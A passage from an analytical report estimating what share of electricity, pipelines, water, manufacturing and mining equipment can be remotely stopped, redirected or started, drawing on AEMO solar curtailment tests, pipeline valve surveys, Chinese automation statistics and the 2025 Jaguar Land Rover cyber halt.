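Poor installation caused the largest loss in February 2024. Sites that hadn't passed their connection test kept exporting 2.0 MW, compared with 0.8 MW from sites that had passed but then failed to respond. In Queensland, larger rooftop systems need a receiver that picks up the signal from the power line. By May 2025, about 71% of sites had one, but only 26% of those passed their first inspection, so about 18% of all sites had a working link. Most of the failures seem to have occurred because the installer had configured the inverter wrongly. After the network companies told installers to correct the faults, 59% of audited sites passed.

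Better checking improves compliance a lot. Under flexible exports, the installer runs a connection test before leaving the property, and solar retailers must keep their pass rate above a rising threshold to continue installing. Even so, SA Power Networks needed about 20 months to get more than 80% of sites to pass. Victoria, which learned from South Australia, reached 70–80% in nine months.

A connection test checks one house at a time, though, and some faults appear only when an operator contacts every house at once. Under the older South Australian scheme, commands went through manufacturers' servers that didn't usually handle so much traffic, and some were overloaded. The operators sent each command only once, so an inverter that missed it kept running. Estimating a fleet's response from a sample of individual tests is therefore risky. Failures are also not independent, because one overloaded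 server can stop thousands of inverters from responding. AEMO wants to test several states at the same time because they rely on many of the same manufacturers.

Other sites worked on the day of installation but stopped working later, for example because a customer switched internet provider, a manufacturer updated the inverter's software, or somebody added a device that interfered with the rest. After a test, Synergy found broken hardware in some of the systems it couldn't reconnect. A measured response rate therefore goes out of date, and it will probably fall if nobody tests the fleet.

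During real activations, systems from four manufacturers took one to three hours to respond, and some devices took up to six. Whether those count as obeying depends on the deadline. AEMO's practical target is 60 minutes, but it would prefer about 15, because after a sudden fault it has 30 minutes to return the grid to a secure state, and the control room needs part of that time to decide what to do. An inverter that stops after three hours can be operated remotely, but it stops too late to help with such a fault.

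AEMO found that no Australian regulation requires manufacturers to keep their servers reliable, even though the grid now depends on them in an emergency. One Victorian network company drafted a service agreement for manufacturers, but then found it had no legal way to put the agreement into effect.

### Legal duty, installed equipment and response

An example from AEMO shows how large the gap between the legal requirement and the actual response can be. Solar systems are generating 100 MW, and the law requires all of them to be controllable. Some owners never register their systems with the network company, which leaves 93 MW. About 15% of the rest choose a fixed low export limit instead of remote control, which leaves 79 MW. Of that, 63 MW is set up correctly, and three-quarters of this capacity responds to the shutdown command. After allowing for the power that households keep using themselves,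 generation falls by 43 MW.

A regulator reading the law would say that the operator can control 100 MW of equipment. The installer's records might show that 79 MW has remote control, and connection tests might show that 63 MW is connected. When the operator sends a shutdown signal, 43 MW shuts down. These figures may all be correct, but only the last is useful in an emergency.

AEMO's proposed performance measure gives 59% rather than 43%, because it also counts 6 MW from inverters that fall back after losing contact and 10 MW that sites on fixed limits never exported. This is a sensible measure of how well the rules protect the grid, but it overstates remote operation, because a fixed limit works all day without anybody sending a command.

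The legal duty can also cover equipment that has rarely been set up to meet it. South Australia's guidelines were meant to let smart meters switch off solar panels separately from the rest of the house. AEMO found that fewer than 20% of the meters it examined could measure solar output separately, and it thinks a similar proportion can probably control it separately. An estimate based only on the guidelines would have counted all of the meters as able to do so.

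The 100 MW is only part of the rooftop solar fleet. According to PV Tech, South Australia's law covers systems installed after September 2020, and older panels can keep exporting power even when the operator sends a shutdown signal. If the law covered half of a state's rooftop capacity and 60% of that half responded, the operator could remotely stop 30% of all rooftop solar capacity, not counting any older systems that owners had chosen to connect.

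Some of South Australia's larger, SCADA-controlled solar plants appear to reduce their own output when the wholesale price is low. If a plant has already switched itself off, the operator can't tell whether it would have obeyed a shutdown command. AEMO recommends testing on a clear day with moderate output, which gives the operator something to measure.

### Switching back on

The Australian commands, like the German ones for surplus power, are instructions to produce less, so the results are little help in estimating how much idle generation an operator could start remotely. A solar inverter needs only daylight and permission to export, but starting a power station can depend on fuel, water, cooling and staff.

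The August 2024 drill recorded how quickly systems came back, which is the closest the Australian tests come to testing a start command. Among the roughly 28,000 sites that had switched off successfully, 95% of those on flexible exports and 85% of those under the older scheme were exporting fully again within an hour of the end of the test. By the next day, both figures were about 99% or higher. These rates are much higher than the shutdown rates, but they cover only sites whose connections had just worked and leave out those that didn't respond to the shutdown command.

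The older scheme did worse partly because some of its technology also sent the reconnection signal only once, so a site that lost its internet connection during the test could miss it. Twenty-six sites, all in that scheme, took more than a month to return, and six apparently still weren't exporting in May 2025. Somebody probably has to visit the house and look for the fault to get them going again, and AEMO found no clear rule about who is responsible for doing so.

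## How much of energy and water supply can be run from a control room?

Nobody appears to have published tests like the German and Australian ones for the rest of the energy and water system. The evidence is mostly counts of installed equipment, and some types of equipment have no count. Broadly, control rooms can stop most of the flow of electricity, oil and gas. They can start much less of it, and how much they can redirect depends on where the network companies have put remotely controlled switches and valves.

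### Commands to machines and requests to people

Grid operators use the word "dispatching" for two ways of controlling a power station. In one, the operator's computer sends a signal that changes the station's output directly. In the other, the operator sends an instruction by telephone or on a screen, and the station's staff carry it out. Only the first is remote operation, because the instruction has no effect unless the staff act on it.

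Many large power stations respond both to requests that their staff carry out and to signals that change output directly. Suppose the staff bring a station up to 400 MW and then let the grid operator's signal adjust it by up to 20 MW either way. The grid operator can then move the output between 380 and 420 MW without the staff doing anything, but must ask them to reduce it to 200 MW. The grid operator might describe all 400 MW as dispatchable, although only a 40 MW band responds to direct commands.

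Batteries are well suited to direct signals because they have no boiler and usually no crew. *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025), from the French energy regulator CRE, reports that batteries already account for 8% of activations of the reserve that automatically restores the grid's frequency.

### From the high-voltage grid to the street

High-voltage substations rarely have permanent staff. Operators in a regional control room open and close the circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a large current. There seems to be no audited figure for the share of breakers they can operate this way, but in rich countries it is probably close to 100%, since the loss of one line can overload others within minutes. Operators have less precise control over where power flows, because electricity divides itself among all the available lines. They can change its path only by switching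 lines in or out or by changing how much each power station produces.

Remote control is much rarer near the customer. Enlit World's *The future role of DSOs* describes a sample of 35 European distribution system operators (DSOs), the companies that run local networks. Almost all had SCADA, but more than three-quarters could remotely control fewer than one in ten of their medium-voltage substations. The data are probably several years old, since these companies had on average replaced only 38.5% of their meters with smart ones, but newer French figures look similar. In CRE's chart of six network companies from 2021 to 2024, none could remotely operate more than 14% of its local substations.

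The control room can usually still cut power to the 86% or more of French local substations that lack remote control. Each one is supplied by a medium-voltage cable, or feeder, and a breaker at the head of the feeder can usually cut off everything on it at once. The share of local substations whose supply can be stopped remotely is therefore far higher than the share with remote control. The local switches matter mainly for redirecting power after a fault.

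Suppose a feeder supplies twenty local substations, each with the same number of customers, and a normally open switch at the far end connects it to a neighbouring feeder. A cable fault trips the breaker and all twenty lose power. If the control room can operate the far-end switch and one switch halfway along, it can isolate the damaged half and restore the other ten substations within minutes. This requires remote control at only two of the twenty substations, or 10%. With two evenly spaced switches along the feeder instead of one, the control room could restore two-thirds of the substations, and with three, three-quarters, so each extra switch helps less than the one before.

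This is probably why the shares are so low. CRE says network companies weigh the cost of each remote-control device against the likelihood of faults and the number of customers affected. The Dutch company Stedin, which has about 20,000 local substations, began adding remotely controlled switchgear around 2014, mainly to shorten outages, according to PAC World's *Full scale distribution automation roll out at Dutch DSO*. *Distribution automation system*, from the international electrical standards body IEC, notes that European feeders are quite short and a fault on one affects few customers, so utilities have no incentive to automate them.

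### Why a power station can stop in seconds but take hours to start

When a large steam-driven power station trips, valves cut off the steam, the fuel supply stops and a breaker disconnects the generator. In a nuclear station, control rods also enter the reactor to stop the chain reaction. Springs or gravity can do much of this work, so the trip takes seconds and needs very little judgment.

Restarting a steam power station after a trip takes a long sequence of steps in a set order. The boiler has to bring the steam to the right temperature, pressure and moisture content for the turbine. The turbine must warm up slowly, or its parts will expand unevenly and may rub together. Staff check pumps, drains and burners around the site, and somebody has to find out why the station tripped. Finally, the generator has to turn in step with the grid before its breaker can close. Modern control systems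 automate many of these steps, but one stuck valve can hold up the rest until somebody reaches it.

EIA's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020), from the US government's energy statistics agency, reports how long different technologies take to go from cold shutdown to full output. Most hydroelectric turbines take less than 10 minutes, most combined-cycle gas plants (which use a gas turbine and a steam turbine together) take 1 to 12 hours, and almost all nuclear plants take more than 12. The 25% figure counts plants only by start-up speed, so it includes some that need a crew on site to start quickly. It suggests that most US plants couldn't reach full output within an hour even if every plant could be started remotely.

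Outside operators often can't use a large power station's own shutdown controls. US rules, for example, require a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor. But the grid operator can usually open the high-voltage breakers that connect the station to the network. The station then has nowhere to send its power and must cut its output sharply or shut down. The grid operator can therefore cut off a nuclear station's supply without access to the reactor's controls, but it can't start the reactor this way.

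Hydropower is the main exception, because starting a turbine mostly means opening gates to let the water in. NS Energy's *ABB to re-energize control at hydro plants generating over 1TWh* describes two Norwegian stations, Straumsmo and Innset, which their owner, Statkraft, says run without staff on site. Their new control system was to cover everything from the high-voltage switchgear to the motors, lighting and heating. Two stations are too few to estimate a national share, and there seems to be no audited count of hydropower stations without permanent staff. But hydropower supplies over 95% of Norway's electricity, so if most of its stations work like these two, operators could remotely start as well as stop nearly the whole country's supply, provided the reservoirs held enough water.

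Operators can start a wind farm without heating a boiler, but only when the wind is blowing. In France, CRE says that most sites on the medium- and high-voltage networks, which include the wind farms, now have a device that lets operators curtail them. Most low-voltage sites, which are largely solar panels, do not. Low-voltage solar on the network of Enedis, the main French distribution company, reached 11.5 GW in 2024, out of France's total of about 48.7 GW of wind and solar. If operators can curtail hardly any of this low-voltage solar, they can curtail at most about 76% of French wind and solar capacity. The figure is probably lower, because some of the larger sites also lack the device and others will fail to respond.

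Some areas had too few controllable wind and solar farms to relieve overloaded lines. Since the summer of 2025, the network companies have been paying owners of low-voltage solar panels who volunteer to fit control devices.

### Pipelines

The best count of remotely operable equipment in energy supply is for pipelines. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) includes a survey of US pipeline companies on how they close the shutoff valves on their long-distance lines. The 28 companies that replied run about a quarter of the national mileage. The figures below cover only populated or environmentally sensitive areas.

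| Type of pipeline | Closed by hand | Closed remotely | Closes automatically | Other, such as check valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 76% | 13% | 10% | under 2% |
| Crude oil and refined products | 56% | 27% | about 0% | 17% |
| Highly volatile liquids, such as propane | 62% | 36% | 0% | 2% |

Across all three types, operators can close about 22% of the valves remotely. That figure excludes automatic valves, which respond to a local pressure or flow reading, and check valves, flaps that fall shut when the flow reverses. Oil companies avoid automatic valves because liquid barely compresses, so closing a valve suddenly can send a damaging pressure wave up the pipe.

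The committee also reviewed 427 incidents between 2010 and 2022 in which operators closed valves. Operators used only manual valves in 48% of these incidents and remotely controlled valves in about a third. On gas lines, they used only manual valves in 84%. A SCADA system was working during about 87% of the 427 incidents. Many companies could therefore watch the pressure fall from the control room but had to send somebody to close the valve.

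These figures understate how much of the flow operators can stop. Pumps or compressors push the oil or gas along from stations 20 to 80 miles apart, and a control room that can shut those down doesn't need to close a valve. Closing a single valve can also halt a whole line. Suppose a gas line has twenty shutoff valves and each has an independent 13% chance of being remotely controlled:

at least one valve closes remotely = 1 − 0.87^20 = 94%

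two particular neighbouring valves both close remotely = 0.13^2 = 1.7%

Closing any one valve stops the line, while isolating a leak requires closing the valves on both sides of it. In practice, companies probably install remote valves in groups, which would lower the 94% and raise the 1.7%, but the difference between stopping a pipeline and isolating one section would remain large.

The sensitive areas contain only about 19% of US gas transmission pipeline mileage and 40% of hazardous liquid pipeline mileage. Nobody seems to have counted the valves elsewhere. The share of valves that can be operated remotely is probably lower there, because a slow shutdown in open country endangers fewer people.

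PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), a rule from the US pipeline safety regulator, requires remote or automatic valves, or an equivalent technology, on most new and entirely replaced lines at least 6 inches across. More than half of US gas transmission mileage dates from before 1970, so the rule will change the network as a whole slowly. A company can also comply by fitting automatic valves that don't accept remote commands.

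### Offshore platforms

The oil and gas industry calls a platform "normally unattended" if crews only visit it. The British government had forty such installations on its register in 1990, according to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament's proceedings. No current figure for the share of platforms that are normally unattended seems to be available for British waters or for the world. Even a complete register wouldn't show how many platforms can be operated remotely. The British criteria included how many visits a platform needed, how many people were likely to be on board and what hazards they faced. A simple platform can meet criteria like these if gas flows through it between visits, even if nobody can change the flow from elsewhere.

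Unattended platforms are often small, with a few wells, so they probably account for a smaller share of production than of platforms.

Some companies have moved the controls of larger platforms off site. Offshore Engineer's *Normally Unmanned Installation News* reported in January 2021 that ConocoPhillips had obtained regulatory approval to remotely operate its Eldfisk 2/7 Bravo facility in the North Sea. Offshore's *Industry advancing unmanned platforms, remote operations* describes a plan by Petronas, the Malaysian state oil company, to move control of a staffed platform to land in stages and have nobody on board by 2023, which would be a first in Malaysia.

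The main obstacle to running older platforms remotely is restarting them. An engineer quoted in Process Engineering's *Remote control* says that most operators of ageing North Sea platforms can't practically run them without a crew, because the equipment won't start up automatically after a trip. Power can fail at different points and leave the plant in any of several states, so people have to work out which switches to reset and in what order. Older platforms also trip more often. An operator on land may be able to shut a platform down immediately but then have to send a crew by helicopter to restart it.

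### Water

Many pumping stations have no staff on site, and a control room can often start and stop their pumps. But no national inventory seems to record what fraction of pumping capacity can be controlled this way. The spread of SCADA is a poor guide to how much can be operated remotely. Nearly all the European electricity companies in the Enlit World sample had it, but most of them could remotely switch fewer than a tenth of their substations.

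Water treatment works are hard to run remotely for long. An operator in the control room can adjust the chlorine dose or wash a clogged filter, but workers on site still receive chemical deliveries, collect samples for the laboratory and clear the intake screens. A works may therefore run unattended overnight but not for a month. After a shutdown, staff may have to flush the system and test the water before anyone can drink it.

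Crews still turn many of the valves under streets by hand, which limits a control room's ability to redirect water between districts. Water towers and reservoirs can supply a town for hours after the pumps stop. An electricity grid can keep supplying power for much less time after generation stops, although batteries are beginning to extend that time.

### Switching off customers

Smart meters may let a network company cut off the supply to individual homes. US utilities had 128.4 million advanced meters at the end of 2023, or 76.8% of all electricity meters, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) by FERC, the US federal energy regulator. The share ranged from 25% in New England to 90% in Texas and three neighbouring states. In the European Union, the share is above 80% in most countries but below 30% in six, according to *Managing the ramp-up of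 electricity distribution investments to better serve grid users* (2026) by ACER, the agency that coordinates national energy regulators.

These shares don't measure how many homes a utility can disconnect remotely. The US definition only requires a meter to record usage at least hourly and report it at least daily, so a meter that can only send readings qualifies. The 76.8% is therefore an upper limit, and no national count of meters with a disconnect switch appears to be public.

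The share that can be disconnected remotely would probably be much lower if it were weighted by electricity used instead of by number of meters. A household meter can contain a switch that cuts off the house's supply, but a factory's current is usually far too large for such a switch, so its meter only measures use. A utility that could disconnect most of its customers individually might still be able to cut off less than half of its demand through their meters.

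CRE says that two-way communication with French meters lets network companies carry out tasks that used to require a visit, and this accounts for much of the €1.7 billion that the meters saved between 2017 and 2024. The standard household meter, Linky, contains a switch that the network company can open remotely to cut off the supply. Some meters restore the supply only after the customer presses a button, so that a cooker left on doesn't start heating in an empty house.

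Grid operators can also reduce demand by paying customers to use less at busy times, which the industry calls demand response. FERC puts the amount available in the seven US wholesale markets at 33.3 GW in 2024, or 6.5% of their combined peak demand. Utilities' retail programmes could have cut demand by 30.5 GW at the 2023 peak, but the two figures shouldn't be added together because some customers may be in both. In France, the comparable certified capacity rose from 5.7 GW in 2022 to 10.9 GW in 2024. Customers there cut their use by 56 GWh in 2024, which is what the full 10.9 GW would save in about five hours.

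Only part of this capacity is remotely operable. In some programmes the utility switches off an air conditioner or water heater itself. In others it sends a message, and a factory manager decides which machines to stop. Some customers in Texas have relays that cut their supply when the grid's frequency falls, without a command from the operator. Industry provides 45% of the potential savings in the retail programmes and households 32%. Household programmes probably rely more on direct switching, since few people would turn off a water heater by hand every time the utility asked. FERC's totals don't separate capacity that a signal can switch off from capacity that depends on someone agreeing to act.

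During a heat wave in June 2025, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, used demand response to cut its peaks by more than 4 GW. Demand reached about 162 GW, so the cut was roughly 2.5%. PJM had 8.5 GW of demand response enrolled the year before, but dividing the cut by that figure would give a response rate only if PJM had called on every enrolled customer at once.

If these measures aren't enough, operators cut off whole neighbourhoods by opening the breakers on their feeders. On 11 August 2025, after PJM lost a substation in the Baltimore area, demand response reduced load by 230 MW. PJM said that this and a voltage reduction limited the forced cut to 20 MW for 28 minutes, when it could have reached 1,200 MW. The 6.5% of peak demand in the US wholesale programmes is only what customers have agreed to give up, and network companies could cut off nearly all of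 the rest from their control rooms without customers' consent.

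## How much of manufacturing can be commanded over a network?

Substations and pumping stations mostly stand empty, so their owners had to connect them to a distant control room. A factory usually has people in it anyway, and its control room, if it has one, tends to be on the same site. Oil refinery operators may change hundreds of settings in a shift from their desks, but still be only a few hundred metres from the valves. No official statistic records how many factories would accept the same commands from another city. This missing data matters because manufacturing produces more than half of the five sectors' output.

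### Continuous plants

Refineries, chemical works, cement kilns and steelworks process material that flows or has to stay hot, so they run day and night. Operators control them through a distributed control system (DCS), which links controllers across the site to screens in one room. A DCS has roughly the same role in a single plant as SCADA has across scattered sites.

Control rooms were originally close to the equipment because early instruments sent their signals as air pressure in tubes, which worked over only about 300 metres, according to *A Technical Survey of Process Control Systems*, a history from Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science. Engineers later replaced the air with the same 4 to 20 milliamp current that the water station's pressure sensor uses, and the first distributed control systems followed in 1975. Distance has therefore not been a serious technical obstacle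 for decades.

These plants accept redirect commands all the time. An operator raises a temperature, cuts the feed rate or changes the proportions of a mixture, and the controllers move the valves. The range is limited, since many processes become unstable if the flow falls too far below the design level, and a refinery can make only what its columns and reactors allow. Still, automatic control covers most of the equipment. In a plan for digitalising its factories, Shandong Province (2022) set a target of more than 98% automation for key production facilities in one industry that uses these systems. This is a target, not a measurement, but officials probably wouldn't have set it so high if workers still turned most of the industry's valves by hand.

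Operators can easily stop a plant from the control room, closing the fuel and feed valves within seconds, but stopping sometimes ruins equipment. A cement kiln has to keep turning slowly as it cools, or it bends under its own weight, and the metal in an aluminium smelter can freeze solid if the power stays off for more than a few hours.

To restart a plant, people have to walk round it checking for leaks, draining pipes and opening the valves that have no motor. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, sells software that guides operators through the start-up and shutdown of speciality chemical plants, which make their products in batches. It describes these procedures as non-routine. The company would gain from advertising a start-up that needed no operator, so its description is decent evidence that most of these plants still need one.

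People also do small jobs during normal running. China Information News (2025) describes a smelter in Tongling that makes 680,000 tonnes of copper a year. A worker opens an inspection hole in the cover of a channel carrying molten copper matte. A laser instrument then measures the matte's composition in under two minutes, which used to take at least an hour, and the result appears in the control room. Software recommends to technicians how much oxygen and flux to add. The furnace settings may well be adjustable from anywhere on the plant's network, but they depend on a measurement that needs a worker at the channel.

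### Factories that assemble things

Factories that make cars, phones or furniture usually automate one machine at a time. In a machine shop, a worker clamps a block of metal into a computer-controlled lathe and starts it. The lathe cuts for perhaps twenty minutes, then the worker takes the part out and measures it. A remote operator can send the cutting program over a network and often stop the lathe, but a start command is useless if nobody has clamped in a new block.

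An assembly line is much easier to stop remotely than to run. Suppose a line has 200 stations along one conveyor, with robots at 50 and people at the other 150. A command that halts the conveyor stops work at all 200, including those where the only equipment is a hand-held screwdriver. Restarting the conveyor produces nothing unless people are at their stations. Measured by output, the line's remotely operable share is 100% for stopping and zero for starting.

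A modern car line constantly redirects its robots, though within narrow limits. Each car body carries an identifier, the line's computer looks up what the customer ordered, and the robot selects the matching program from those in its memory. The robot can weld an estate car after a saloon without a worker intervening, but welding a washing machine would require different parts, clamps and grippers as well as a different program.

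Safety rules also restrict remote starting. Industrial robots mostly work behind fences, and opening the gate stops them. International standards generally require someone to press a reset button at a spot with a clear view of the fenced area before the robots can move again. When a technician switches a robot to manual and takes the handheld controller, the robot must ignore commands from anywhere else.

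### How far up the network a command can begin

Above the machine controllers there is usually a control room or a line computer. Above that, many factories have a manufacturing execution system, software that assigns jobs to machines and tracks the work. At the top, business software handles orders, purchasing and stock, often for many factories.

A decision at the top can reach a machine without anyone on the factory floor approving it. If a dealer changes an order from a red car to a blue one, the business software revises the schedule, the execution system passes it on, and a paint robot changes colour. However, the dealer can only choose from the listed options. Commands that begin lower down the chain can do more. For example, an engineer connected directly to the robot's controller could rewrite its movements.

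In many factories the chain breaks where somebody has to print out the schedule or type it into the machine. Chinese officials use an indicator that accounts for this, counting a firm as ready for "smart manufacturing" only if at least half of its key processes are under automatic control and it has largely connected that equipment to its management systems, and its purchasing and sales to production. China's 2024 plan for digitalising the raw-materials industries, *原材料工业数字化转型工作方案（2024—2026年）* (2024), aimed to bring more than 20% of firms to level 3 or above on a digital maturity scale. Presumably at least four-fifths were below that level when officials wrote the plan, even though these are continuous industries with plenty of automatic control.

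According to Deloitte's *Physical AI*, one obstacle to putting AI in charge of machinery is that a factory's controllers and execution software may not be able to work with an AI platform. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, only 3% of firms had extensively integrated AI that senses and acts on the physical world, although the firms expected the figure to reach 18% within two years.

Some manufacturers run whole plants remotely. In 2017 Air Liquide opened a centre near Lyon to control 22 of its industrial gas plants in France. Air separation is unusually well suited to remote control because the raw material is air and much of the product leaves by pipe. A company that receives its materials on pallets would gain less from moving its control room, because it would still need people on site.

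### What the official figures count

China publishes the closest measure to the share of manufacturing that can be operated remotely. An industry ministry official told a briefing that 68.6% of key processes at firms in key industries were under numerical control at the end of 2025 (Ding and Yang, 2026, *工业和信息化部:我国将开展高质量行业数据集建设先行先试*). The ministry's figure was 24.6% in 2012 and 55.3% in 2021, so it has risen by a little over three percentage points a year.

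*关于开展全省规模以上工业企业两化融合及数字化转型重点指标评估工作的通知* (2022), a notice from the Jiangsu Department of Industry and Information Technology, defines the rate. In continuous industries, it is the proportion of key processes covered by process control systems, such as industrial controllers or distributed control systems. In factories that make separate items, it is the proportion covered by computer-controlled machine tools and similar systems. A computer-controlled lathe that a worker loads, starts and stops by hand therefore counts in full, even if it isn't connected to a network. The rate measures automatic control, which is necessary for most remote operation but doesn't guarantee it.

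Two features of the method make the 68.6% harder to interpret. In Jiangsu, the overall rate is a simple average of firms' rates, so a workshop with five machines counts as much as a steelworks. If large firms are more automated, as seems likely, a figure weighted by output would be higher. But firms also report their own data, and managers have a reason to overstate their rates because the Jiangsu department told local officials to explore using the results to select model firms and award preferential support.

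The same notice defines a more useful measure, the share of digital production machines that are on a network, including those that can exchange data with a control system. But this share would still count a machine that only reports its temperature.

Broader Chinese figures are less informative about control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, found that 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). New accounting software might count as an upgrade. CAICT's *智能工厂发展报告* (2026), a report on smart factories, uses stricter criteria. It counts more than 35,000 factories at the basic official level, over 8,000 at the advanced level, over 500 at the next and 15 at the top. China has roughly half a million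 industrial firms above the size at which official statistics include them, so even the basic level covers fewer than one in ten, assuming one factory per firm. This share is far below 89.6% almost entirely because the two figures count different things.

European figures are lower and mix control with monitoring. AllThatStats' *Internet of Things by size class of enterprise* reproduces the Eurostat survey's description of the internet of things as devices or systems that can be "monitored or remotely controlled via the internet". A firm with one security camera and a firm whose whole plant accepts outside commands would both answer yes. About 29% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used such devices in 2021. Among manufacturers that used them, 32% did so for production processes, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises*. If manufacturers were about as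 likely as other firms to use the devices, about 9% of manufacturers used them in production.

We can't say how fast that 9% has grown, because until 2020 the questionnaire put monitoring or automating production in the same answer as managing logistics and tracking products, and in 2021 Eurostat introduced new categories. The OECD's database on business technology isn't an independent check, because it takes its European figures largely from Eurostat.

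The US Census Bureau asked firms about robots in its 2019 Annual Business Survey. *Automation and the Workforce*, an analysis of the answers by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found that fewer than one in ten manufacturers used robots but that those firms employed nearly half of all manufacturing workers. A count of firms can therefore be misleading, and the 9% for Europe probably has the same weakness. The survey measured only whether a firm had robots, so a firm with one counted the same as a firm with a thousand. It also covered 2016 to 2018, which makes it a poor guide to factories now.

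The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) estimates that 5 million were operating in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories in China installed 354,000 of the year's new robots, or 59%. IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots* says the federation collects data from nearly all suppliers and estimates how many robots are in operation. Nobody checks whether each robot still works or whether it takes commands from a network.

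Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an automated, reprogrammable machine that can move in three or more directions. This excludes motorised valves, so a refinery could run entirely from its control room and own no robots, while a car plant with a thousand robots might need hundreds of people on every shift. Robot counts provide almost no information about the continuous industries, which operators can control most fully over a network.

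The federation also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 for 2025, with South Korea highest at 1,066, about one robot for every nine workers. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports that between 2020 and 2025 density rose by 35% in the European Union, 24% in North America and 147% in China.

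Comparisons between editions can be badly misleading. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave South Korea 1,220 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024, which would mean a fall of 13% in a year when Korean factories installed another 30,000. In 2024 the federation put China's density at 470 for 2023. The figure is now 193, although China now has more robots, because the federation has switched to employment data from China's economic census. Density also rises if a factory dismisses workers, even if it buys no robots.

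### Factories without workers

A few factories practice "lights-out" manufacturing, running for long periods with nobody on the production floor. The standard example is the Japanese company Fanuc, whose robots build other robots. *Fade to Black* (Null and Caulfield, 2003) reported that they made about 50 a day and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. If so, people still came back at least once a month. Fanuc's products also suit unattended production, because it designs both the robots it makes and the robots that make them.

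Other well-known automated factories have more people in them. At a Philips factory in Drachten in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers around the clock. The journalist John Markoff, who visited for *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012), found several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as at a Philips plant in China. Deloitte writes that the carmaker BYD's plant in Xi'an is about 97% automated and is in essence a robotic factory, but doesn't say what the 97% is a share of. If it means steps in the process, a car that takes 1,000 steps would still need people for 30 of them, and the line would stop without those people.

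How long a machine can run alone depends first on how much material people load into it. Suppose a milling machine has a rack of 24 metal blocks, each clamped to a pallet, and takes 40 minutes to machine each one. It can run for 16 hours, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. A day shift then removes the finished parts, replaces worn cutters and reloads the rack. Much of what machine shops call lights-out production follows this pattern, which moves all the loading to the daytime without reducing it.

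Breakdowns limit the time further, particularly when machines depend on one another. Suppose a machine jams at random once every 100 hours on average and needs a person to clear it. One machine working alone has about an 85% chance of getting through a 16-hour night. For a line of 20 such machines, where one jam stops everything:

chance of no jam all night = e^(−20 × 16/100) = 4%

A factory can leave space for parts to queue between machines, so that one jam doesn't immediately stop the next machine. The machines still need repairs, and maintenance probably keeps more people in highly automated factories than any other job.

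A factory that runs without workers can't necessarily be controlled from outside. The milling machine would finish its 24 parts with the network unplugged. But companies that leave machines unattended at night usually want to be able to check on them from home, and quite possibly to stop them, so lights-out factories are probably more remotely operable than most.

### The Jaguar Land Rover halt

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, shut down its own computer systems at the start of September 2025 after intruders got into them. It lost more than a month of production, though no one has reported that a hostile command reached any of its factory machines. JLR began restarting its factories in stages on 8 October and returned to normal output around the middle of November.

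The robots and conveyors presumably still worked, but the company had lost the information a car factory needs about what to build. Suppliers deliver seats, dashboards and wiring in the order in which the cars will come down the line, since few plants have room to store every version. Without the systems that send out that order, the right seat doesn't arrive for each car. The company also needs computers to pay suppliers, ship parts to garages and register finished cars. Workers could perhaps have run individual machines by hand, but they wouldn't have known which parts to fit.

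The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major cyber incidents, estimated that the halt cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It modelled lost production of nearly 5,000 cars a week at JLR's British plants. The centre warned that the cost would be higher if the incident turned out to have seriously affected factory equipment. According to the UK's Office for National Statistics, British motor vehicle output fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which helped push the whole economy into a slight contraction that month.

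The halt shouldn't count towards the remotely operable share, because no command stopped the equipment. It belongs with the indirect effects, like a factory stopping in a blackout. But counting only networked machines would underestimate how easily a factory can stop. A car plant with every robot off the network would still be exposed if its schedule came from an office computer.

### A range for manufacturing

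None of these figures converts directly into a remotely operable share, so the estimate below relies heavily on judgment. It assumes that continuous plants produce a third of manufacturing value added, which is roughly right for the United States if food factories are grouped with assembly plants. The ranges for each kind of plant allow for commands that fail. "Start" means to resume production after a full stop, with nobody on site helping.

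| Command | Continuous plants | Other factories | All manufacturing, from the plant's own network | All manufacturing, from off site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85–95% | 30–60% | 48–72% | 10–36% |
| Redirect | 60–85% | 10–25% | 27–45% | 5–23% |
| Start | 5–15% | 5–15% | 5–15% | 1–8% |

The 30–60% range for stopping other factories is below China's 68.6% because the Chinese figure includes machines with no network connection and covers key industries that China has spent heavily on automating. The range isn't much lower because stopping one conveyor can stop a whole line. The figure for redirecting is lower because many factories can't change what they make without new tools and parts. The range for starting is low mainly because people must load materials, reset safety systems and check the equipment.

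The last column assumes that between a fifth and a half of the capacity that can be controlled over the plant's own network can also be controlled from outside the site. This is by far the weakest assumption in the table. Eurostat's survey implies that only about 9% of European manufacturers had internet-connected devices in production in 2021, which suggests a lower fraction. But large firms, which produce most of the output, are more likely to have such devices, and many companies let equipment makers connect from outside to diagnose faults. Some of those connections are view-only, while others allow full control, and a company may switch them on only when something breaks. If the true fraction were 80%, operators off site could stop between 39% and 57% of manufacturing, instead of 10% to 36%.

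## How much mining and farm machinery can be directed from a distance?

Unlike factory machines, most mining and farm machines have to travel to the material they work on, so anyone running them from a distance has to steer them as well as switch them on. About 4% of the world's mining trucks are equipped to drive themselves under the direction of a control room. The share is far higher in one region of Western Australia that produces roughly a third of the world's iron ore, where staff in Perth direct much of the work. Farming has nothing comparable, and probably only a few per cent of its output worldwide depends on equipment that takes remote commands.

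### How a driverless truck gets its orders

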